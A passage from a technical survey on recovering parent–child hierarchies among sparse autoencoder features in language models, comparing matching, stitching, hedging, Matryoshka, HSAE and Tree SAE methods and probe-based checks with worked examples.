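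Another family started from "Luminous Blue Variables", a class of unstable massive stars. Two additional features in the largest SAE had this feature as their nearest match, though neither represents a kind of star. One was for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which describe an expanding universe, and the other for Lyman break galaxies. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the matches may come from the similar abbreviations LBV, LTB and LBG. The narrower SAEs had no broader feature that would have been a suitable parent for either.

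Such errors can occur even when the cosine is very high. When O'Neill and colleagues compared SAEs for astronomy with SAEs for computer science, they found ten pairs of features with cosines above 0.95 but little overlap in meaning. One pair matched "substructure in dark matter and galaxies" with "subgraphs and their representations". This shows that similar wording can be enough to align two directions, but it does not give an error rate for matching across widths, because these SAEs were trained on different collections of text.

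The links were also tested for consistency across three SAE widths. If splitting produces a tree, matching a feature from the widest SAE to the middle one and then to the narrowest should lead to the same ancestor as matching it directly to the narrowest. For each feature in the narrowest SAE, the test compared the sets of descendants from the two routes. Some sets agreed perfectly, but nearly all of these had three features or fewer. In most other cases, the overlap was between 0 and 0.6. The larger families, where a tree would be most useful, were therefore the least consistent. The number of active features also rose with width, from 16 to 32 to 64, so width may not be the only cause of the inconsistency.

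This check takes little compute and needs no labels, so it seems worth running on any tree with three or more widths. It can show that a tree is unreliable, though two routes may still lead to the same wrong parent.

### Stitching

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether wide SAEs have features that add information a narrow SAE lacks. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted one feature at a time from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, they called the feature novel because it had supplied missing information. If the error rose, the feature had duplicated information the narrow SAE already supplied, and they called it a reconstruction latent because it could replace similar features in the narrow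 SAE.

When a feature from a wider SAE was added to a narrower one, its highest decoder cosine with any of the narrower SAE's features predicted fairly well whether the error would fall or rise. For GPT-2, features below about 0.7 tended to reduce the error and features above it tended to increase it. For Gemma, the boundary was about 0.4. When Leask and colleagues compared the GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the wider SAE's features had no close match in the narrower one. One of these features was for the phrase "make sure", and its cosines with the nearest features in the narrower SAE were only about 0.3. Adding all the features below the cutoff reduced the narrower SAE's error by almost 10 percent.

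The two-concept model suggests where such a boundary might come from. Let the model's vector on "Paris" be a·f1 + b·f2. The narrow SAE has only a "city" feature, and the wide "Paris" feature adds b·f2 + δ·a·f1, where δ is the degree of absorption. The squared error on "Paris" is then

```
before inserting "Paris":  b²
after inserting "Paris":   δ²·a²
```

Inserting the feature increases the error if δ·a is greater than b, which is also when the decoder cosine, δ·a / √(b² + δ²·a²), exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. The boundary in GPT-2 is very close to this value, but the boundary in Gemma is lower, so this account is incomplete.

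A clean child has δ = 0 and always counts as novel. It does add new information, namely what distinguishes Paris from other cities. A child that has absorbed a large share of its parent counts as a reconstruction latent. Stitching therefore measures whether a feature repeats information, not whether it has a parent. Using the 0.7 cutoff to identify children would discard the cleanest ones.

Stitching also showed that some wide features resemble several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow SAE with three features for colours and three for shapes. A wider SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates one feature instead of two. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". Its nearest neighbour then depends on tiny differences between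 two equally good parents. When Bussmann and colleagues drew their trees for the children's-story model, they kept only the highest-scoring parent of each feature, which simplifies the display but hides any other parents.

To break down features from a wide SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split the "Einstein" feature into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

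The parts the meta-SAE finds in "Einstein" are informative, but only some are plausible parents. Einstein was a scientist and a famous person, but electricity is at most a related subject, and the capital E is a fact about his name. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so matching "Einstein" to a narrower dictionary could produce a feature with any of these relations to it.

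### Stability between training runs

If a feature in a wide SAE has no match in a narrow one, the difference in width may not be the reason. Two SAEs of the same width can also differ, for instance because they were trained with different random seeds. Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of features in their GPT-2 SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same width. They do not say whether the SAEs differed only in their seeds, and the result covers one small model, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

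Trees could be unstable even if 94 percent of features reappear. A link needs both its parent and its child to reappear, and if each had an independent 94 percent chance, both would do so for about 88 percent of links. When both reappear, the link could still change if two narrow features, such as "blue" and "square", are almost equally close to the child.

Sparsity also affects how many features recur across dictionary widths. With 16 active features per abstract, O'Neill and colleagues found over 1,100 features in their narrowest SAE that had near-copies (cosine similarity above 0.95) in both wider ones. The number fell sharply as they allowed more active features. These counts cover individual features, so they don't test the parent–child links. Testing the links would require retraining every SAE with new seeds, rebuilding the tree, and counting how many of the original pairs return.

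### Hedging in the narrow dictionary

The children's-story SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues show how a narrower dictionary can avoid absorption. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature is active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature is not active on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature has absorbed it. A coverage test within the wider SAE would therefore reject the corresponding feature as the parent of the "Lily" feature, while a test of the "Lily" feature against the narrower SAE would find its parent. The second test works only if the narrower SAE has no "Lily" feature of its own.

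The narrow SAE has a different problem, feature hedging. A dictionary without room for a "Paris" feature can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the Paris direction into "city". *Feature Hedging* demonstrates this with an SAE that has only one feature. The parent concept f1 occurs in 25 percent of the vectors, and the child concept f2 occurs in a fifth of those and nowhere else. After training, the SAE's single feature is a mixture in which f2 has about a quarter of the weight of f1.

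A short calculation gives nearly the same value. Suppose the encoder and decoder share the direction f1 + h·f2, scaled to length 1, and there are no constants. The vectors are f1 with probability 0.20, f1 + f2 with probability 0.05, and otherwise zero. The average squared error is

```
0.30 − [0.20 + 0.05·(1 + h)²] / (1 + h²)
```

The error is 0.050 with a pure parent direction (h = 0) and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at h ≈ 0.24. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because f2 occurs only where the feature is already active.

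In this case hedging does not harm coverage. The feature's activation is 0.97 on the parent concept alone and 1.20 when the child is present too, so it is active on all the child's tokens. Hedging also helps decoder matching by raising the cosine between the narrow parent and a clean child from 0 to 0.23. But concepts can also mix when they are merely correlated. If hotels often appear in texts about cities, a narrow "city" feature may contain some of the hotel direction, and a wide "hotel" feature will then resemble it. In the toy experiments, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this mixing when the correlation was weak. When two concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature acquired a negative component of the concept it was not tracking, and a stronger penalty did not help.

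To measure hedging in real SAEs, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 new features to a trained SAE, continues training, and measures how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones. It uses an unextended copy trained on the same text as a control and subtracts the movement expected for random directions. Absorption should not affect the result, since it does not change the parent's decoder direction. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but it was above zero at every width. The broadest features in a family tree usually come from the narrowest dictionaries, so hedging is likely to have mixed them the most.

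The same procedure might be used to find parents. In one SAE with 8,192 features, a newly added feature responded to stylesheet files in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component of the new feature's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link such files. *Feature Hedging* treats this as a likely hierarchical relation, since stylesheets are one of several things that "rel" can link. But a stylesheet is not a kind of "rel", and correlation alone would produce the same change, so "rel" is at most a candidate parent.

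### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs combine the widths in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained one for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features, in which the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720, as well as the full set. Leaving aside a small term that keeps features from going permanently inactive, the loss is

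```
loss = sum over the five widths m of ‖x − x̂_m‖²
```

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. Suppose "city" is among the first 2,048 and "Paris" is not. If "city" becomes inactive on "Paris", the later "Paris" feature can repair the full reconstruction but not the smaller one. Absorption now has a cost that it lacks in an ordinary SAE.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a batch Top-K SAE. It needed an average of one feature per letter, while the batch Top-K SAE needed three. However, its reconstruction explained 70 percent of the variance, down from 72 percent for the batch Top-K SAE. For the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 features had separate features for Lily and Sue and still kept a general feature for female words.

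*Feature Hedging* objects that the inner dictionaries are themselves narrow SAEs, so their features mix in parts of their children. This also distorts the children. If the parent feature contains a little of both Paris and Tokyo, it adds some Tokyo whenever Paris occurs, and the "Paris" feature has to subtract it. The decoder directions of siblings then contain negative components of each other, even though the underlying concepts do not.

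The mixed parent seems reasonable for a coverage test. If most city tokens name one of a few famous cities, the average city vector contains some of each of them, and a feature in that direction still detects cities. But the parts specific to those famous cities may have unwanted effects if someone uses the parent's decoder direction to represent the concept of a city or to change the model's behaviour.

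Hedging adds child directions to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts them, so changing the weight on the inner losses can make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner-loss weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. When the children occurred on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's samples, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, hedging still added a little of the most common child's direction to the parent's encoder, and absorption still subtracted a little of the rarest child's. A parent can therefore pass a test more easily with one child than with another even when the two relations are equally strong.

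Since Matryoshka SAEs do not assign parents, researchers still have to add links afterwards, with the same risk of choosing a merely similar feature.

### HSAE

HSAE learns parent–child links during training. In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues trained four SAEs together on 100 million activation vectors from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had widths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, each with an L0 of about 50. Every 5,000 training steps, they assigned each feature's parent by finding the most similar feature in the next narrower SAE, using encoder cosine by default. A feature can have only one parent.

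Two additions to training bring the features of a family closer together. The first is a penalty for each parent, weighted by 0.01:

```
‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²
```

The other addition is random substitution. When computing the reconstruction, training replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions at a rate of 5 percent. A feature's contribution is its activation times its decoder direction.

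Luo and colleagues evaluated the links with coverage, reverse coverage and a logical-OR distance. The logical-OR distance is the number of errors made by assuming that a parent is active exactly when at least one of its children is. Suppose "city" is active on ten tokens, and at least one of its children is active on seven of these and on two others. The assumption is wrong on the three tokens where only "city" is active and the two where only its children are, so the distance is 5. Luo and colleagues do not give the unit of their published distances, but the values grow roughly in proportion to L0, which suggests that they are errors per token, summed over many parents.

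The baseline consists of separately trained SAEs of the same widths, linked afterwards by the same rule. Each cell gives HSAE first and the baseline second:

| Model and layer | Coverage | Reverse coverage | Logical-OR distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
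| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

HSAE does better on these measures in every comparison. On Gemma, its coverage is also far above chance for a typical parent, because at an L0 of 50 the average feature in the three parent dictionaries is active on only 0.6 to 2.4 percent of tokens. Still, when a child is active at layer 13, its parent is inactive almost a quarter of the time. On Qwen3-4B this happens about two thirds of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a strict hierarchy.

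The comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training penalty encourages what the metrics measure. If a parent's contribution has to equal the sum of its children's, the parent must be active when a child is, unless the children's contributions cancel out, and inactive when none of them is. Removing the penalty raised the logical-OR distance at layer 13 from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random substitution raised it by only 0.9. This shows that the penalty works, but two features can satisfy it without being a true parent and child. In the toy model of Shen and colleagues, HSAE missed most of the true parents.

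The penalty may damage some good parents. A "city" feature should respond to a small town that has no feature of its own. In HSAE, the town's token incurs a penalty because no child is active, so training pushes "city" to cover only the cities that have their own features. When only one child is active on a token, the penalty disappears only if that child contributes exactly what the parent does. This suits a child that replaces its parent in a wider dictionary, but not one that adds detail to the parent.

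Luo and colleagues also treat higher reverse coverage as an improvement, although a broad parent should score low on it. The width doubles at each level and about a fifth of the features have no parent, so there are only about 1.6 children for every possible parent. Some links probably join two copies of the same feature, which would raise both coverage averages by an unknown amount.

The language-model judge provides more independent evidence, because training did not optimize its answers. Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs and gave Qwen3-Max up to 15 passages for each feature, including the ten with the strongest activations. They asked it whether one feature's concept was a subset or more specific version of the other's. Yes answers were more common for HSAE than for the baseline. But the question did not require the judge to identify the parent, so the answers do not test the direction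 of the link. Luo and colleagues also do not report the rate of yes answers for random pairs. Features that are active together more often will tend to have more similar passages, which could raise the rate of yes answers even without a better hierarchy.

HSAE also reduced absorption on the first-letter test, whose labels were not used in training. At 16,384 features, its absorption score was 7.8 percent, half the baseline's 15.6 percent. At 2,048 features, where absorption was rare, its score was 1.7 percent, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.2 percent. These results are good evidence that training the widths together can keep some broad features intact, but they do not test whether the features assigned as their children are correct.

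## Checking feature pairs against probes for labelled concepts

Coverage, decoder cosines and matching across widths all compare SAE features with one another. If a feature called "city" is actually active on capitalized names of any kind, these comparisons may never reveal it. Detecting the error requires labels from outside the SAE that mark which tokens name a city and which of those name Paris. Grandien and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used small synthetic datasets to compare SAEs with a known hierarchy. Larger tests use subjects such as spelling, geography and biology, where people have already defined the hierarchy.

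### One probe for every node

A hierarchical probe set contains one linear probe for each node of a labelled taxonomy, for example "place", "city", "Paris" and "Tokyo". Every example of a child also counts as an example of its parent, so a Paris token is a positive example for "Paris", "city" and "place". Labelling it only as "Paris" would make it a negative example for "city". The "city" probe would then learn to exclude Paris, the same gap that absorption produces in a feature.

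*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses labels of this kind for 200,000 English words (first letter and first two letters), about 69,000 cities (country and continent) and about 123,000 species (six levels from kingdom to genus). It compares SAE features with the labels directly, without probes. For each label, the test tries every feature at every activation threshold, keeps the combination with the highest F1 on half of the examples, and reports its F1 on the other half. Suppose 1,000 tokens name a city, and a feature exceeds its threshold on 900 of them and on 300 other tokens. Its F1 is 2·900 / (2·900 + 300 + 100) = 0.82. The second half is needed because the best of 131,072 features may fit the first half partly by luck.

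The SAEs in this test were trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072, as the theory predicts. However, the geography test used separate questions for countries ("what country is [city] in") and continents, so it can show that an SAE has a feature for France and a feature for Europe, but not that both are active on the same text.

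### Assigning features to nodes

F1 is one way to choose a feature for a node. In their study of first letters, Zhang and colleagues instead chose the narrowest feature active on at least 70 percent of a letter's tokens. This rule and the best-F1 rule picked the same feature in 63 percent of cases. With either rule, the chosen feature closely matched the letter only 5 percent of the time. More often, it was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times too broad. For example, the feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to stand for a "b" near the start of a token.

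This looseness can put a child under the wrong parent. Words that begin with "tw" have a "w" in second place, so the "w" feature covers them too. Because the "w" feature is narrower than the "t" feature, the rule assigns "tw" to "w". Zhang and colleagues checked 1,614 nested pairs of labels in each of 36 SAEs, and only 0.8 percent of the assigned features were nested in the same way. In 39 percent of cases parent and child received the same feature, and in 29 percent neither feature contained the other. But when a letter had a usable feature, that feature covered 96 percent of the two-letter prefixes below it. Testing the parent feature on the child's labelled tokens is therefore safer than testing it on the tokens of whichever feature the rule assigned to the child.

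Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, worked in the opposite direction, from the feature to the WordNet category. They listed the ImageNet classes on which a feature was active and found the lowest category that contained them all. The feature's score, which they call ontological coverage, is the share of that category's classes on which it is active. Across all layers of the image model DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors. In the last layer they plotted, 90 features active on more than one class matched a category exactly. The matched categories included whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

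One stray class can sharply lower this score. Suppose a feature is active on all five classes of some instrument and on one bird class. The lowest category that contains both instruments and birds might include nearly all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the score would drop from 1 to about 0.006. A feature that is active on only one class always scores 1.

### Why some children must be left out of training

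A trained probe has thousands of weights, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that it can score well by memorizing particular words. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and see how well the same kind of probe learns those labels.

Memorization is especially misleading when a probe is used to test for a parent concept. Let f1 again be the city direction and f2 the direction specific to Paris. Suppose the model represents Tokyo as f1 but Paris only as f2, so it doesn't encode Paris as a city. A "city" probe trained on both can learn the weights f1 + f2 with a threshold of 0.5. It scores 1 on both, which would wrongly suggest that the model encodes "city" on Paris tokens. A probe trained without any Paris tokens learns f1 and correctly scores 0 on Paris.

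The whole child category has to stay out of training, both as a positive and as a negative example. Holding out only some sentences about Paris is not enough, because the word is the same in all of them. Testing on other held-out cities can then show whether the probe works on cities it has not seen. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* split its cities within each country, so every country appeared in both halves. The overlap matters less there, because choosing one feature and one threshold leaves little room for memorization.

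### What the negatives remove

The choice of negative examples decides whether a "Paris" probe contains the city direction. This is easiest to see with the mean-difference method, which *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes as one of two common ways to get a direction from contrasting examples:

```
w = average of positives − average of negatives
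```

Suppose the model's vector is f1 + f2 on "Paris", f1 on other cities, and zero elsewhere. If a fraction r of the negative examples are other cities, then the difference-of-means probe for "Paris" is w = (1 − r)·f1 + f2.

| Negatives | w | Cosine with "city" | Cosine with what is particular to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other tokens, 1% of them cities | 0.99·f1 + f2 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Half cities, half other tokens | 0.5·f1 + f2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
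| Only other cities | f2 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first of these probes is much use for finding the parent of "Paris". The last probe would give a perfect "city" feature a score of zero. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which describes an AI agent for interpretability work, takes a similar approach to the last probe. It instructs the agent to use pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that carries the concept, such as "he" and "she". Applied to "She flew to Paris" and "She flew to Tokyo", this method cancels the city direction and leaves the difference between the two cities, which makes the probe good for telling siblings apart.

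A trained classifier can leave out the city direction even if its negatives are all other tokens. The only negatives that are hard to distinguish from Paris are other cities, and f2 alone separates Paris from those. In this toy case, the weights that leave the widest margin between Paris and everything else are exactly f2. Noise in the activation vectors and a penalty on large weights both push the classifier back towards the mean difference. Two people could therefore train "Paris" probes on the same tokens and disagree about the parent of "Paris", so it seems worth checking first whether a "Paris" probe contains much of the "city" probe's direction.

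### The reconstruction score

Cao and colleagues use a probe for the child to test whether a parent and child share a meaning:

```
score = min( d*·d_child , d*·d_parent )
```

Here d_child and d_parent are the two decoder directions, and d* is the weight vector of a probe that separates the tokens on which the child feature is active from all other tokens. All three vectors have length 1. The score is high only if both decoder directions point towards the child's concept. If they are at right angles to each other, as they nearly are in practice, the score cannot exceed 0.71.

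The labels for this probe come from the child feature's own activations rather than from people. The score can therefore be computed for any feature, but it doesn't test whether the feature's name is accurate. If the "Paris" feature were also active on "plaster", the probe would learn both, and the pair could still score well. Training the probe on human labels for Paris would also test whether the feature matches its name.

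In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues replace the score with a rank. A pair passes if both features are among the five in the SAE whose decoder directions are most similar to the probe. With 24,576 features, a random feature has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of being in the top five, so an unrelated parent would seldom pass by luck. But related features, such as a second "Paris" feature or a grandparent, would also pass. If "place", "city" and "Paris" each contribute an equal, separate part to the activation vector, all three have a cosine of 0.58 with the probe. A true parent can also fail because close relatives of the child fill all five places.

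A feature that isn't a parent can also pass if it often occurs with the child. If hotels come up on 70 percent of the Paris tokens and almost nowhere else, the mean-difference probe is about f1 + f2 + 0.7·h, where h is the hotel direction. The probe's cosine is 0.63 with "city" and 0.44 with "hotel", and 0.44 may well be enough to put "hotel" in the top five. Its coverage of 0.7 would also pass a threshold of 0.6. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general, that a direction can predict a concept well by picking up whatever varies with it. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best predicted the concept differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

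### Results on GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues applied the top-five criterion to SAEs for layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. From each SAE, they took 100 parents from the more active half of the features and used binary MCS to find candidate children. For Tree SAEs, they also tested the links assigned during training. A clearly larger share of pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Top-K, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs (which select features one after another), whichever way the children were chosen. The assigned links passed slightly more often than the pairs found with MCS. Tree SAEs also did better than Matryoshka SAEs when the SAEs had about 6,000 or 49,000 features.

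Part of this advantage comes from training for the property that the test measures. A Tree SAE has to reconstruct the activation vector from its broad features alone and again with the narrower ones added. Write S_p and S_c for the alignment of the parent and the child with the child's concept. If the decoder directions are at right angles, the derivation in *Tree SAE* reduces to

```
ordinary loss  ≈ 1 − S_p² − S_c²
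Tree SAE loss  ≈ 2 − 2·S_p² − S_c²
```

| Case | S_p | S_c | Ordinary loss | Tree SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the child | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both contribute equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent copies the child's concept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't discourage an unrelated parent. The Tree SAE loss does, but it is lowest when the parent becomes a copy of the child, an outcome Cao and colleagues acknowledge. This is presumably rare for a parent with several children, since it can't copy all of them. Some of the assigned links still fail the criterion.

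The score did detect the two failures of coverage described earlier, the party feature under "time" and the dense feature 3098, but it also produces an error that coverage should correct. Feature 7487 stands for "Monday", and its parent by the coverage measure is the "time" feature, 1343. In the ranking for the "Monday" probe, 1343 is third, behind feature 4002 in second place. Feature 4002 is active on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to stand for numerical prefixes. By the score alone, it would be the better parent. It apparently shares spelling with "Monday", and a coverage test will reject it if it is seldom active on the tokens where 7487 is. Cao and colleagues conclude that a pair should satisfy both conditions, with coverage ensuring that the parent is broad enough and the score ensuring that it is relevant.

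### What absorption does to the combined test

Requiring both conditions has a cost, which the two-concept model shows. The probe is trained on the model's activation vectors, so absorption in the SAE does not change it. Its direction is f1 + f2, scaled to length 1. The parent's decoder direction is f1, and the child's is f2 + δ·f1:

| δ | Parent's alignment | Child's alignment | Score | Coverage | Both conditions |
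|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1 | Pass |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | Fail |

The score is 0.71 throughout, so it can identify a true parent that absorption has stopped from firing, but the coverage condition then rejects the pair. Absorption can also raise the score. If the model's vector on "Paris" is 3·f1 + 2·f2, a clean pair scores 0.55, because the child supplies the smaller part of the vector, and a fully absorbed pair scores 0.83.

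A second probe can help here, this time for the parent. It should come from human labels, with the child held out of training. On each of the child's tokens, one then records whether the parent's probe is positive and whether the parent's feature is active:

| | Parent feature on | Parent feature off |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent probe on** | The concepts are nested in both the model and the SAE | The SAE misses a concept that the model encodes |
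| **Parent probe off** | The feature is active for some other reason | The model does not seem to encode the parent here |

Suppose the "city" and "fruit" features are each active on 20 of the 500 "Paris" tokens, so both have a coverage of 0.04. The "city" probe is positive on 480 of the tokens, but the "city" feature is off on 462 of those, which points to a fault in the SAE. The "fruit" probe is positive on only 10 tokens, and both the probe and the feature are off on 471, which points to a false parent–child claim.

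Tokens in the upper left cell support the claimed pair, though they would support a grandparent just as well.

The upper right cell contains absorption but also other failures, so one still has to check, as the first-letter absorption metric does, that the child feature supplies the parent's direction. An SAE from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a clear example of absorption, using spelling labels instead of a probe. With 2,048 features, its main feature for words starting with "a" fired on every word starting with "ah", but only 24 percent of those starting with "ab", 34 percent with "ap" and 39 percent with "as". Three other features fired on most of these words instead. The decoder direction of the "ab" feature was roughly 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", so it included some of the parent's direction. In an SAE with 512 features, a single "a" feature fired on at least 88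 percent of each group. The parent feature's coverage recovered at the largest widths, and the drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest ones.

The first check in the lower left cell is how strong the activations are. The "time" feature's activations on party names belong in this cell, and they were faint. Strong activations may mean that the feature is broader than its name or that the probe missed the concept. The table can't be filled in for a dense feature such as 3098, because nobody can interpret it and so there is no concept to label.

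Tokens in the lower right cell count against the claim that the model nests the two concepts, provided the probe works on other held-out children. Zhang and colleagues' figures show how much this cell can matter. Where a letter's feature was broader than the letter, it typically missed only 3 percent of the letter's tokens. The probe was right on 36 percent of those misses, compared with 97 percent of the tokens the feature caught, so the model itself encoded the letter weakly on most of the missed tokens. Where the feature matched the letter closely, it missed 18 percent, and the probe was right on 81 percent of the misses, so those were mostly failures of the SAE.

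### Linear encodings of hierarchies across layers

An ordinary probe may also be off because it is not good enough at finding the parent. The study that Sakata and colleagues published in April 2026 allows a comparison, since they ran their linear maps alongside simpler methods. They call their approach Linear Hierarchical Encoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, it takes the vector of a child such as "Osaka" at layer 12 and the vector of its parent "Japan" at layer 21. It approximates the model's computation between them by a linear map, estimated from eight examples, with a separate map for each level of the hierarchy:

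```
parent vector ≈ W · (child vector) + b
```

Running the map backwards from the parent's vector gives a direction at layer 12 for "part of Japan". The method assigns a new child to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector. Because the direction comes from the parent's own vector, the method can handle parents not used to estimate the map.

The comparison included a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and a simple average of the children's vectors. Each cell gives the share of children assigned to the right parent, then the share of successful edits to the model's prediction:

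| Method | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of children | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Linear maps | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

The classifier did worse than the linear maps everywhere, even though its training included some of the test data. Sakata and colleagues included that data because the classifier cannot predict labels it has never seen. For people, it found the right parent 63 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the linear maps. A probe that doesn't fire is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the parent than it might seem. But the linear maps can't replace the probe in the diagnostic table, because they always choose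 some parent and have no "off" output.

The maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions in the models' activation vectors, so a parent may be spread over more directions than one feature or one probe can capture. Because a parent's vector at layer 21 need not resemble its trace in the child's vector at layer 12, a probe should come from the same layer as the SAE it checks.

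These experiments also show a difference between what can be read from a model and what the model uses. When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and applied it to another, it often still found the right parents, but the edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. In Qwen3 14B, the maps assigned 80 percent of organisms correctly within the domain, but only 12 percent of the edits worked. A positive probe result likewise shows only that the information is present. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes an earlier test of whether the model uses it, which is to delete the probe's direction from the activation vectors and measure how much the model's performance changes.

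### When the probe or the taxonomy is wrong

Even a good probe can make enough errors to account for every token in a small cell of the diagnostic table. Zhang and colleagues' first-letter probe was right on 95.8 percent of test tokens. At that rate, about 21 of 500 child tokens would be in the wrong row. The errors are also uneven, since the probe did worst on non-English words. The best estimate of the error rate for "Paris" would come from held-out cities with similarly common names.

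Most city names are capitalized and most tokens are not, so a "city" probe trained against all other tokens could learn little more than "capitalized name". It would then be positive on "Monday" as well as "Paris". Adding more names of people, rivers and companies to the negative examples removes this shortcut without removing the city direction.

Whether a concept can be detected also depends on the surrounding text. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, no SAE of any width reliably detected a city's continent until the text included a question about which continent the city was in. Sakata and colleagues also use prompts that request the higher-level category. A model may not encode "Europe" when it processes a sentence about a delayed train to Paris, and a probe trained on questions may fail there for that reason alone. If coverage was measured on ordinary text, the probe needs to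 be trained on ordinary text too.

Finally, the model may not organize concepts the way the taxonomy does. WordNet reflects its editors' choices, and a biologist's tree puts dolphins with the mammals even if the model groups them differently. A strict tree also allows only one parent per concept, but "tw" has two among the letter features. Sakata and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping only relations that the model got right in the multiple-choice quiz. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed about a tenth of the places at the lowest level, but more than half of the research topics. Some relations the model didn't know probably remained, because a guess among five options is right one time in five. The filter makes a failed test more informative, since the model can usually identify the relation when asked, but the success rates then exclude the relations it gets wrong.

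## Which topic-hierarchy metrics carry over to features

Probes need labels, and most features stand for concepts that nobody has labelled. Researchers who build topic models face a similar problem when they arrange the themes of a document collection into a tree without knowing the right tree in advance. They have developed several scores that need only the tree and the text. Some of these scores are unreliable for SAE features because feature absorption makes them improve when the hierarchy gets worse.

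### From topics to features

A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of documents. In the classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. The model generates each word by picking a topic according to its share of the document and then picking a word from that topic. A hierarchical topic model also arranges the topics in a tree, with general topics near the root. Griffiths, Jordan and colleagues (2003) proposed this structure in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*. In *Tree-Structured Neural Topic Model*, Isonuma, Mori and colleagues (2020) obtained a topic about carrying from reviews of laptop bags. Its top words are "pockets", "carry" and "strap", and one of its children has the top words "books", "school" and "carry".

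There is also a formal link to SAEs. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, define a topic model for embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole document or image. In LDA, a document is a collection of words drawn from its topics. In their model, it is a sum of many small vectors, each pointing in the direction of one topic, plus noise. They show that the most probable topic strengths for a given embedding x are those that minimize

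```
‖x − W·a‖² / (2σ²) + β · (sum of the strengths in a)
```

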